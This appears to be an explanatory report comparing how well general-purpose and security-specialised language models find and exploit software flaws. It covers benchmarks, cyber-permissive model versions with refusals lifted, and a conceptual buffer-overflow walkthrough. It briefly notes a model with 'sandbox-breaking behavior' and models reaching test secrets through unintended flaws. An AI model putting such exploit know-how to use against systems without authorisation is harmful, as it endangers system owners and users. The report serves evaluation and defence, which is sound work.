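# Offensive cybersecurity ability of general-purpose and security-specialised language models

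## Attacks, models and the meaning of specialised

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it, and the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude can also write code, run it and operate other software. These abilities can be used for offensive cybersecurity, which means breaking into computer systems or making them do things their owners haven't allowed. Security firms do this at their clients' request, while criminals and intelligence services do it without permission. Researchers measure the offensive ability of both general-purpose models, which are trained for many kinds of task, and security-specialised models, which get further training on security texts, security tasks or recorded attack sessions. The main question is whether a model needs that further training to attack a system, or whether general skill at coding, reasoning and using tools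 is enough.

General-purpose models can carry out difficult attacks on simulated networks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, uses a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated network in which an attack has to go through several linked steps. Its designers planted no route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two general-purpose OpenAI models compromised the network in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Vishal Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a configuration error put the models further inside the network than AISI had meant, so the runs are weak evidence of whether they could get in from outside. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and its research summary,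 *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), cautions that the results therefore do not reflect the models in public use.

A second test supports this. Irregular, a company that evaluates the security skills of AI models, gave Astra a set of objectives against current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest class.

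Security training can still be worthwhile. General-purpose models are already trained on a good deal of security text, though outsiders can rarely find out how much, and OpenAI still thought it worth training a separate security model on top of Astra. The useful question is how much general training and security training each contribute, and answering it requires some terminology.

### The words for an attack

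A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that lets a person do something they should not be able to do. For example, suppose an office coffee machine takes prepaid cards and charges them only after it pours. If its designers didn't consider that someone might pull the card out halfway, that person can get coffee without paying.

An employee pulls her card out of the coffee machine and the display freezes. She doesn't get a coffee, but she has a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the flaw is real. A colleague then spends a week working out exactly when to pull the card so that the cup fills and the card's balance doesn't change. His procedure is an exploit, an input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a definite unauthorised effect. In software, the equivalent of the frozen display is usually a crash, and turning a crash into an exploit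 can take a great deal of work.

A flaw is a zero-day while the manufacturer doesn't know about it, because the manufacturer has had no days to fix it. It becomes a one-day once the manufacturer publishes a notice and an update, though every machine without the update remains vulnerable. One-days are easier to exploit because the notice describes the flaw and the update shows what the manufacturer changed. A model that exploits a one-day may therefore have started from a good description of the flaw, while a model that finds a zero-day had to discover the flaw itself.

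Companies do not always distinguish between these terms. OpenAI, for example, refers to "proof-of-concept exploits", which could mean anything from a crash to full control of a machine, so it is worth checking what effect a tester required.

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* divides offensive work into narrower skills. Vulnerability research is finding weaknesses in code. Exploitation is writing a working exploit for a weakness that has already been found, including getting past modern systems' defences. Identification is recognising that a particular system has a known flaw, for example because it is missing an update. A model may be good at one of these skills and bad at another.

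The same taxonomy distinguishes knowledge from capability, which Irregular defines as applying knowledge to reach a goal. It deliberately excludes coding, planning and the orchestration of long tasks because they are not specific to security. But Irregular acknowledges that coding skill and cyber capability are probably highly correlated, and that weakness in planning and orchestration commonly holds AI systems back. If much of what limits an attack lies outside security, a developer who improves a model's coding and planning for ordinary customers also unintentionally makes it better at attacks.

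### Where the skill comes from

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and code and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the average of −log p(next token | text so far), which is small when the model gives the true next token a high probability. Public text includes manuals, source code, vulnerability notices and hackers' accounts of their own work, so pretraining also exposes the model to security material.

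Continued pretraining trains a model further on a narrower collection of text, minimising the same loss as in pretraining. It mostly adds knowledge. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B, a small open model, by continuing pretraining on security text.

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of tasks paired with good responses, so that it learns to respond in the same way. The examples might be questions and answers, or complete records of someone working through a security exercise. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model which requests to refuse.

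In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. Security work and ordinary programming both suit this method unusually well, because a program can often check whether an exploit worked and can run tests on ordinary code. General-purpose models go through reinforcement learning too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). General training and security training therefore differ in their material, and a developer can include some security material when training a model that it sells as general.

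A trained model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it has to work as an agent, a model that acts through tools and uses the results to decide its next step. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes another command, perhaps hundreds of times. The software that runs the commands, called the harness, also supplies the tools, the memory, the standing instructions and any checks on the work.

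Developers can change a harness without changing the model. OpenAI updated its Codex harness when it released Astra, and reports that the new model and harness together completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of web use, 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol set-up. Because both changed, readers cannot tell from this figure how much Astra alone contributed.

### Four things called a "cyber model"

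Press reports and product pages use "cyber model" for at least four different things.

"Security-specialised" sometimes refers to a general-purpose model that is good at attacks, such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI takes this to mean that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the broadly released version will review and patch code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Such a refusal doesn't show whether the model is able to write one.

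A cyber-permissive version is a model whose developer has reduced its refusals or filters for security requests. Claude Mythos 5.2 is one example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable, although many people think of Mythos as a hacking model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement dates from June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Mythos 5 as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

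Security specialisation changes the weights of the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* calls it a version of Astra.

Finally, a company can leave the model as it is and build security software, called a harness, around it. One example is Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, monitors repositories as the code changes and tracks whether anyone has fixed the findings.

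A model can combine several of these kinds of specialisation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that some customers can run Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security. This puts a cyber-permissive version into a security harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber also combines two kinds. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company trained the model both to refuse less and to do better at specialised work such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions only the first change when it calls the model a "more cyber-permissive version" of GPT-5.6 Sol.

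### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A newer base model, fewer refusals, better tools and a larger budget can each raise a score. If several change at once, readers cannot tell from the score which one caused the increase.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) relays the most quoted figure about the model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same research harness. A substantial part of this fivefold gain may come from ordinary progress between general models rather than from security training. GPT-6 Cyber is based on Astra, which is a generation newer than Sol, and Astra without any extra security training solved about two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as Sol did. The two tests use different tasks, so comparing their ratios can't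 show how much of the gain came from security training.

Refusals distort scores even more. OpenAI built an internal test of how often its models will respond to advanced security requests, such as developing exploit chains or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. It completed 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved defenders that removes the filters OpenAI runs around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. On these requests, nearly all of the refusals came from the model's own training rather than the outside filters, so a model described as having its "safeguards removed" can still refuse almost everything a tester asks. The test measures willingness to respond, so the rise from 2.0% to 95.0% could occur without any gain in skill.

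Filters can also change which model answers a test. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security. A tester who sends exploit tasks to Fable could therefore be scoring Opus's answers.

Security training often reduces refusals, which makes it hard to hold them fixed when comparing a specialised model with a general one. One solution is to count only the tasks that the general model agrees to attempt. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber still beats Astra on most cyber tasks under that condition, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites the trade publication CyberScoop. This is the right comparison to make, but the claim comes from the company that sells the model.

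Tools matter, as the Codex example shows, and "tools" should include anything else the model starts with, such as network access, login details or a description of the flaw. The misconfigured start in Zero Energy was this kind of advantage.

Results also depend on the budget, which testers measure in turns of the agent's loop, tokens, money or repeated attempts. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, a test of turning a flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into a full exploit. Sol, the general model, did better with the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed with 600. OpenAI says the Cyber model tends to reason at greater length and use more tokens, so a tight limit probably counts against it. A reader who saw only the 300-turn result might therefore overestimate how much security training had harmed the model's performance.

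Models with the same success rate can also differ in cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but Mathur gives AISI's median cost per successful run as $168 for the newer model and $429 for its predecessor.

These questions are worth putting to any claim that one model attacks better than another:

1. Do both systems start from the same base model? If one is a generation newer, some of the gap is general progress.
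2. Were the refusals and filters equally loose for both, and did the testers count a refusal separately from a failed attempt?
3. Did both have the same harness, the same access and the same information about the target?
4. Did both get the same budget of turns, tokens, money and attempts, and does the ranking survive a larger one?

Measuring what one of these ingredients adds requires varying it and keeping the others fixed. A study that compares harnesses, for instance, should use the same model in each.

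Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos rediscovered 89.6% and Opus, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%. Disabling the safeguards removes much of the effect of refusals on the comparison, but the base models also differ, so the 8.3-point gap does not isolate the effect of security training.

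## From explaining a flaw to exploiting it

After rediscovering a published flaw, as Mythos and Opus did in Anthropic's comparison, an attacker still has to use it to achieve something, which is usually much harder. A model can explain a flaw as clearly as a professional security bulletin and still fail to exploit it.

The work between a good explanation and a working attack falls into steps. Each produces something that a tester can check.

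| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | A question about security | An answer | Compare it with an answer key |
| Summarising an advisory (a public notice about a flaw) | The notice | A short account in plain words | Have a reader compare it with the notice |
| Locating a flaw | Source code, sometimes with a description | The faulty lines, or a verdict on a piece of code | Compare it with the flaw that the developers fixed |
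| Triggering a crash | Source code, usually with a description | An input that crashes the program | Run it on the versions before and after the fix |
| Gaining a controlled effect | A crash | The power to read or change chosen values in memory | Put a random value in memory and see whether the exploit can read it |
| Running arbitrary code | Control over some of the memory | A program that follows the attacker's instructions | Protect a secret that only such code could reach |
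| Chaining flaws | Several flaws with limited effects | Access that no single flaw gives | Look for the final goal, or for milestones on the way |

### One flaw, step by step

An imaginary photo viewer opens files that each contain a caption and a number giving the caption's length. The viewer sets aside memory for 100 characters, then copies as many characters as that number specifies. If a file has a caption of 300 characters, the last 200 overwrite whatever the viewer stored just after that space. This kind of flaw is called a buffer overflow.

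A model that only recalls facts can define a buffer overflow. Given a manufacturer's notice about a flaw in its photo viewer, a model can also summarise that a malicious photo can corrupt the viewer's memory and that users should install the update. To locate the flaw, the model has to find the instruction in the source code that copies a photo's caption into memory and notice that nothing checks whether the caption fits. To trigger a crash, it has to build a file with an overlong caption that still looks enough like a photo for the viewer to reach the caption.

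The crash proves that the caption damages memory, but the attacker doesn't yet control the damage. They gain control by choosing what changes. Suppose the viewer stores the photo's width just after the caption. The right characters in the right place set the width to an enormous number, and the viewer then displays the memory beyond the photo as part of the picture. The attacker can now read information that the viewer should never show, including where the viewer's code sits in memory.

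With that information, the attacker can use the overflow again to replace a stored address that determines which instruction the processor runs next. The viewer then runs the attacker's code. If the viewer is inside a sandbox, which separates it from the rest of the computer, the attacker needs another flaw, perhaps in the operating system, to reach the owner's files. Using the two flaws together is called chaining.

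### Why an exploit tolerates so few mistakes

Suppose the summary wrongly says the viewer has room for 120 characters. An office manager who reads it will still install the update, so the mistake does no harm. An exploit with the same mistake puts the new width 20 places too late and overwrites the real width with junk.

An exploit has to match the exact state of the running program, which the source code alone doesn't reveal. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) explains why matching that state is especially hard in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Other programs use the kernel's memory at the same time and keep changing its layout. Some flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. A small change in configuration can call for a different strategy, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong.

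Defences make it even harder for an exploit to be exact. Address randomisation loads a program's parts at different places each time it starts, so an attacker can't rely on an address from an earlier run. This is why the attacker in the photo example had to read memory before redirecting the program. Another defence, the stack canary, places a secret value in front of an important address. An overflow that reaches the address usually changes the secret too, which causes the program to stop.

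The number of steps also matters. If an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A model that looks excellent at every single step therefore fails about two times in three. But computers give feedback, so a model can often see that a step has failed and try again. If it gets three tries at each step, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001. The attack then succeeds with probability

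0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99.

The second calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but a model that misunderstands a step will often make the same mistake again. If half of the failures come from misunderstandings that no retry will fix, three tries raise the success rate of each step to only about 95%, and that of the whole attack to about 60%. The model also has to notice a failure before it can retry. It is obvious when an expected crash doesn't happen, but a wrong guess about the layout of memory may cause no trouble until several steps later.

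### Tests of knowledge

Multiple-choice questions are an easy way to test what a model knows. CyberMetric has about 10,000 of them, on subjects such as cryptography and network security. According to *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026), language models generated the questions from technical documents and human experts approved the content. The leading models got perfect or near-perfect scores on a selection of 80 questions, so that selection no longer distinguishes between them.

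CyberCertBench is harder because it uses questions from engineers' certification exams. Keppler and colleagues collected them from public websites where candidates share exam material, then checked the answers by hand. A model must choose every correct option and no wrong one. The researchers treat 80%, a typical pass mark, as the level of a human expert. The best models passed on Cisco networking, but none scored above 62.4% on configuring Fortinet's security products. That weakness is relevant to attacks because an exploit has to work against a particular version of a particular product.

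Knowledge scores also predict practical ability poorly. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines knowledge questions with privacy tasks, simulated networks, capture-the-flag tasks and contests between teams. In a capture-the-flag task, the solver breaks into a purpose-built system to retrieve a hidden string. In the contests, each team attacks the other's system while defending its own. The paper reports knowledge scores of about 70–89% and success rates of 20–40% in these multi-step contests.

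The contest figure probably exaggerates the gap. It is the share of matches a model won, and two equally good opponents can't both win most of their matches. GPT-5, for instance, won 40%, drew 40% and lost 20%.

A better comparison uses Cybench, a set of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Qwen3-32B, an open model, and GPT-5 did about equally well on CyberMetric's knowledge questions, answering 88% and 87% correctly, but GPT-5 solved 28% of the Cybench tasks while Qwen3-32B solved only 10%. Alias Robotics, the company behind CAIBench, also entered its own models, but this comparison doesn't involve them.

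The models scored between 61% and 74% on CAIBench questions that require interpreting threat reports. This is the closest CAIBench comes to testing whether a model can summarise an advisory.

A model that calls all code vulnerable will never miss a flaw, so tests of whether models can locate flaws also include harmless code and count the false alarms. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, asked models whether each of 150 code samples was vulnerable, and gave credit for a real flaw only if the model also named the right type. The general-purpose models raised false alarms on 15% to 46% of the harmless samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the real flaws, but labelled 69% of all samples vulnerable.

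The researchers who ran the test also develop security-specialised models, and one of their own models had the lowest false-alarm rate, so their ranking needs independent confirmation. False alarms are easier to settle, because a model that claims to have found a memory flaw can try to use it to crash the program.

### CyberGym and the crash

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can produce an input that triggers a known flaw, given a short description of the flaw and the source code from before the fix. It uses 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds programs random inputs to see what breaks.

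An attempt succeeds if it crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The test includes the fixed version because large programs often have several flaws. If a long caption still crashes the photo viewer after the update, the model has found a different flaw or the manufacturer's fix was incomplete.

CyberGym defines a crash broadly, because its testers build each program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. A caption one character too long would stop the photo viewer in CyberGym, whereas the ordinary version might keep running.

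An agent's success also depends heavily on how much information it gets. An agent using GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9% with a description. It did better still when the researchers added a record of the original crash and then the patch. The best result in the paper was 22%, by GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) uses a longer version of the exercise, with 920 flaws, in which an agent must find the flaw, trigger it and write a patch.

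An attacker who can crash a program still has much more to do to control it. Google's service found the original crashes by trying random inputs and did not try to exploit them. Researchers can't always show that even a serious flaw is exploitable. *When Flaws Cascade* (2026) examines JavaScript engines, the parts of browsers that run the code on websites. Its researchers selected 241 flaws that had a high severity score or had earned their finders a reward, and obtained exploitable proofs of concept for 75. The others may also be exploitable, but a high severity score doesn't prove that they are.

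### ExploitBench and the steps after the crash

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities and grades each one separately to show where a model got stuck, which a test that only records success or failure can't do. It uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, with the engine's normal defences left on. Models received a description of each flaw and its patch, but no input that triggers a crash.

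The capabilities form five groups:

- reaching the faulty code;
- triggering the flaw, for example with a crash;
- controlling memory inside V8's sandbox;
- learning addresses, or reading and writing memory, outside the sandbox;
- redirecting the program and running chosen code.

A program checks every capability, so a model earns no credit for just claiming success. To check whether an exploit can read memory, the program writes a random number there and sees whether the exploit returns it. It runs this check in three rounds, with a different memory layout each time. None of the 429 attempts that relied on fixed addresses earned credit.

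Each model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run, and Lee and Brumley counted the best result of the three. For some of the models, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage. Claude Mythos Preview, the earliest of the Mythos models, was not publicly available.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Effects outside the sandbox | Ran chosen code |
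|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest public models could often trigger a flaw and sometimes gain control inside the sandbox, but they almost never escaped it. GPT-5.5 did run code on one flaw through Codex, OpenAI's harness. Lee and Brumley doubt that a larger budget would have helped the public models much, because many runs stalled before using all their turns. The tasks were possible under the same limit, since Mythos Preview completed 18 of them. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study that uses ExploitBench, separately reports the share of runs that escape the sandbox, because several public models struggled at this step.

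### ExploitGym and running code

The only goal in ExploitGym is a demanding one, to run code without permission. It covers 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model is given a description of the flaw and an input that already triggers it, so the task begins roughly where CyberGym's ends.

The testers put a secret string where only unauthorised code can reach it, and the model has to retrieve it. Another model reads the record of the attack and judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. In a sample of 58 attacks, one of the two judge models agreed with human experts on all of them and the other on 56.

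This judgment lowers the scores considerably. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 210 and 120. In the other tasks where they retrieved the secret, the models got in another way, often through a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. That still takes skill, but it doesn't show whether they could have exploited the intended flaw.

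One successful run shows how much work can remain between a crash and a working exploit. GPT-5.4 started with five lines of code that crashed a developer version of V8 but caused a harmless error message in the ordinary version. The agent worked out the underlying cause and changed the input until the ordinary version read past the end of an object in memory. It built on this to read any memory it chose, then calculated where the code it needed was and redirected the program. But the testers had switched off several defences, and with those on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run code.

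Nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym, because some of the flaws can't be exploited this far. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators privately put the exploitable share at 60–70% with the defences off. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of all tasks, or about 27% of the exploitable ones if 65% are exploitable.

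Attacks on websites and attacks with several stages need other tests. *Ulysses* (2026) introduces a test that runs each exploit against a working web application and checks for one of eight visible effects. Most earlier tests checked for a crash or a correct label. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) covers longer attacks, using ten vulnerable machines and giving credit for milestones such as finding a password or getting administrator access. The best of ten models completed 35% of the milestones on average. The researchers left out expensive models, so this result is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

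### One model on two scales

Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, scored 74% on CyberGym. On ExploitGym, the model solved 15 of 898 tasks (1.7%).

These percentages are not directly comparable. OSS-Fuzz had already crashed every program in CyberGym, so every task has a successful answer, and Epoch AI thinks only about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to use. Perhaps a third of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible. CyberGym also counts minor memory errors as successes if sanitizers detect them, while sanitizers have to be off in ExploitGym because they would stop an exploit at its first illegal operation.

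Harder targets explain little of the difference. ExploitGym includes V8 and the Linux kernel, which are harder than most of the programs in CyberGym, but its ordinary programs come mainly from CyberGym's collection, and Opus solved only 12 of the 520 tasks that use them. Even if half of those tasks were impossible, its success rate on the rest would be below 5%.

Opus could usually make a program crash but could rarely use the crash to take control of it. Lack of time doesn't explain this. The standard limit was two hours, and when Wang, Schiller and colleagues allowed six, Opus gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes. The requirement to use the intended flaw doesn't explain it either, since Opus retrieved the secret by any route in only 36 tasks.

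### What goes wrong in failed attacks

Readers can't tell from scores alone whether a model missed the flaw or found it but couldn't exploit it. Koyalwar, who works for the security vendor ProjectDiscovery, investigated this in *Watching Agents Work* by reading the logs of failed attacks on websites built for testing. All the models were general-purpose, and none had source code, hints or instructions on how to conduct an attack.

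Of 54 failed runs, 46 attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the exploit. Only one failed because it didn't find the flaw. The published account doesn't classify the other seven.

Many of the mistakes were tiny. One model worked out the entire attack correctly but failed because it hadn't encoded an ampersand in a web form. Another read the right server name in a file, then sent requests to the wrong server 24 times in a row. A reader might not notice such a slip in a written explanation. The 24 requests also show why it is optimistic to assume that tries are independent.

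Koyalwar concludes that these models have trouble acting on what they know, and that more knowledge wouldn't help much. This fits the CAIBench results, but the evidence is limited because he classified the failures himself and couldn't tell whether a model lacked the ability to finish or would have finished in another run. The results of two methods he used to separate these cases differed by a factor of about five.

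The finding may not apply to other software either. Koyalwar's models often guessed the type of flaw from the look of a web page, which is much harder with hundreds of thousands of lines of source code. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% on CyberGym without a description of the flaw, which suggests that finding the flaw was a serious obstacle there, at least for a 2025 model.

Dahiya and colleagues got a very different result even on websites. They built five web applications with a total of 118 known flaws, and general-purpose models without specialist tools found only 4–8% of them. However, Dahiya's models were supposed to find every flaw, while Koyalwar's had to find one way in. Koyalwar's measure is closer to the problem of an attacker, who may need only one flaw, and Dahiya's is closer to the defender's problem.

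### Where the gap has narrowed

The gap between explaining a flaw and exploiting it has narrowed most in tasks that ask a model to crash the vulnerable program. The best score in the original CyberGym paper was 22%, and by June 2026 Epoch AI considered the test essentially saturated. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a similar rise on capture-the-flag tasks, with the top Cybench score going from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The low Cybench scores in CAIBench are therefore out of date, though the two evaluations also used different harnesses.

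Models have also become much better at turning a known memory flaw into running code. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 54, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Mythos Preview solved 157. Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos Preview exploited one ExploitBench flaw with a method that Lee and another exploit developer had rejected as too complex to work reliably.

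Defences still stop most of these exploits. Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched on the standard defences and repeated the tasks that each model had solved without them. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The kernel tasks were hard even without the defences. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

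Newer models can probably exceed these limits. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber has produced Linux exploits, which suggests that the Linux results are dated, although that model had security training. The general-purpose GPT-6 Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's challenges, though neither solved the hardest ones.

Long attacks have also become easier. In late 2025, Irregular found that models were good at individual commands but tended to lose track of the overall plan, and that long chains of steps were an effective barrier. Less than a year later, both Astra models got through AISI's Zero Energy network, though with the unintended head start.

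These tests mostly leave out the uncertainty an attacker faces about a real target. ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model the exact version of the program it has to attack. Lee and Brumley point out that a real attacker may not know the version, and that the memory may be in a different state from when the exploit worked.

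## How tests separate original attacks from remembered ones

A model that produces a working exploit may have devised it or copied a published one. Copying is enough to attack a system whose owner is slow to install updates, but it doesn't help against a flaw that nobody has written about. Testers therefore try to determine how much of an attack is original, though people use "original" in at least four senses.

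### Four senses of "original"

In the weakest sense, an original attack is a new exploit for a published flaw. Suppose the maker of the coffee machine announces that customers can get free coffee by pulling their card out early, but doesn't say when. A customer who works out the timing has found a new exploit. Before crediting a model with a new exploit, a tester has to know that the model never had access to anyone else's, in training or during the test.

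A model might instead find a previously unknown flaw of a familiar kind, just as a customer who has seen one machine charge only after it delivers might notice that the station's ticket machine does the same. The evidence has to come largely from the software's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaw is real and that nobody had reported it to them.

An attack can also be original if it combines known flaws in a new way. For example, one known flaw might let anyone open a coffee machine's service menu, and another might let the menu refund purchases that never happened. Neither flaw is much use alone, but together they let an attacker take money from the machine. A tester has to check that no published attack already combines the flaws, and that fixing either one stops the attack.

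The rarest kind of originality is a new class of attack. For example, an engineer might discover that the keypad makes a slightly different sound for each digit, so a phone left on the counter can record people's PINs. If nobody had thought of using sound to steal a secret before, this would be a new class of attack, and the makers of many kinds of machines would have a problem. To check that it was new, experts would have to search the literature for precedents, and they could never be sure they hadn't missed one.

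### GPT-4 and 15 published flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) made an early claim about new exploits for published flaws. It tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications. The agent had a browser, a terminal, web search and the published description of each flaw. With five tries at each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none.

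Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%). Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it. But without a description, the agent still identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of them, so the descriptions must have helped with more than finding the flaw. They may have contained details the exploit needed, or given the agent something to search for on the web.

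The main objection to the study is that GPT-4 could search the web. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. Most were a few lines long. He also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without letting it search, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include. He thinks the study shows that GPT-4 is good at finding and assembling existing material, which is useful but doesn't amount to writing an exploit.

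Eleven of the flaws in the paper became public after GPT-4's training data ended in November 2023, and the agent exploited nine of them, so memory from training is an unlikely explanation for most of the successes. This doesn't affect Rohlf's point, because an agent with web search can read exploits published after that date. The researchers didn't release their agent's logs, and OpenAI had asked them not to publish their prompts, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 13 exploits the agent copied.

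Fang and colleagues don't appear to have replied to Rohlf directly. Several of them worked on a follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which tested agents on 14 real flaws without giving them descriptions. A planning agent explored each system and sent other agents to try particular kinds of attack. This team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier set-ups. "Zero-day" in the title means that the agents hadn't been told about the flaws, which were already public. The follow-up shows that better organisation helps agents find flaws, but answering Rohlf would require repeating the original test with the descriptions and without web access.

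### Contamination and its remedies

A model without web access can still use what it learned in training. Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or answers in a model's training data. For an exploit test, this could mean the exploit itself, an article about the flaw, or an attack on a similar flaw in the same program. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they usually have to design the test so that remembering doesn't help.

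One remedy is to test models on flaws published after their training data ends. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* ("N-day" means the same as one-day). Microsoft published the flaws in January and February 2026, after the training cutoff of every model in the test, and the models had no internet access. The models received what an attacker would have on the day of the update, including the software before and after the fix and Microsoft's short notice about the flaw.

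Claude Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws and turned eight into full exploits, which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes but completed no exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of them and fully exploited at least one.

This is good evidence that the models can write new exploits for published flaws, though it comes from the company that makes the models. It is not evidence that they can find unknown flaws. They may also have learned the general techniques from older Windows exploits, as a human expert would.

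New flaws soon become less useful for testing originality, because articles and exploits about them can enter the next model's training data. Privately built targets last longer if nobody leaks them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SRE-Bench, a set of 262 program files made from 19 private programs. The model must work out how each program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. This is strong evidence that Astra can analyse software it has never seen, but analysing a program is only part of attacking it.

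Testers can also use unpublished flaws in real software. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges, 21 of which rely on a zero-day. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and Sol on one. Both models had the source code but couldn't have learned about the zero-days from published reports.

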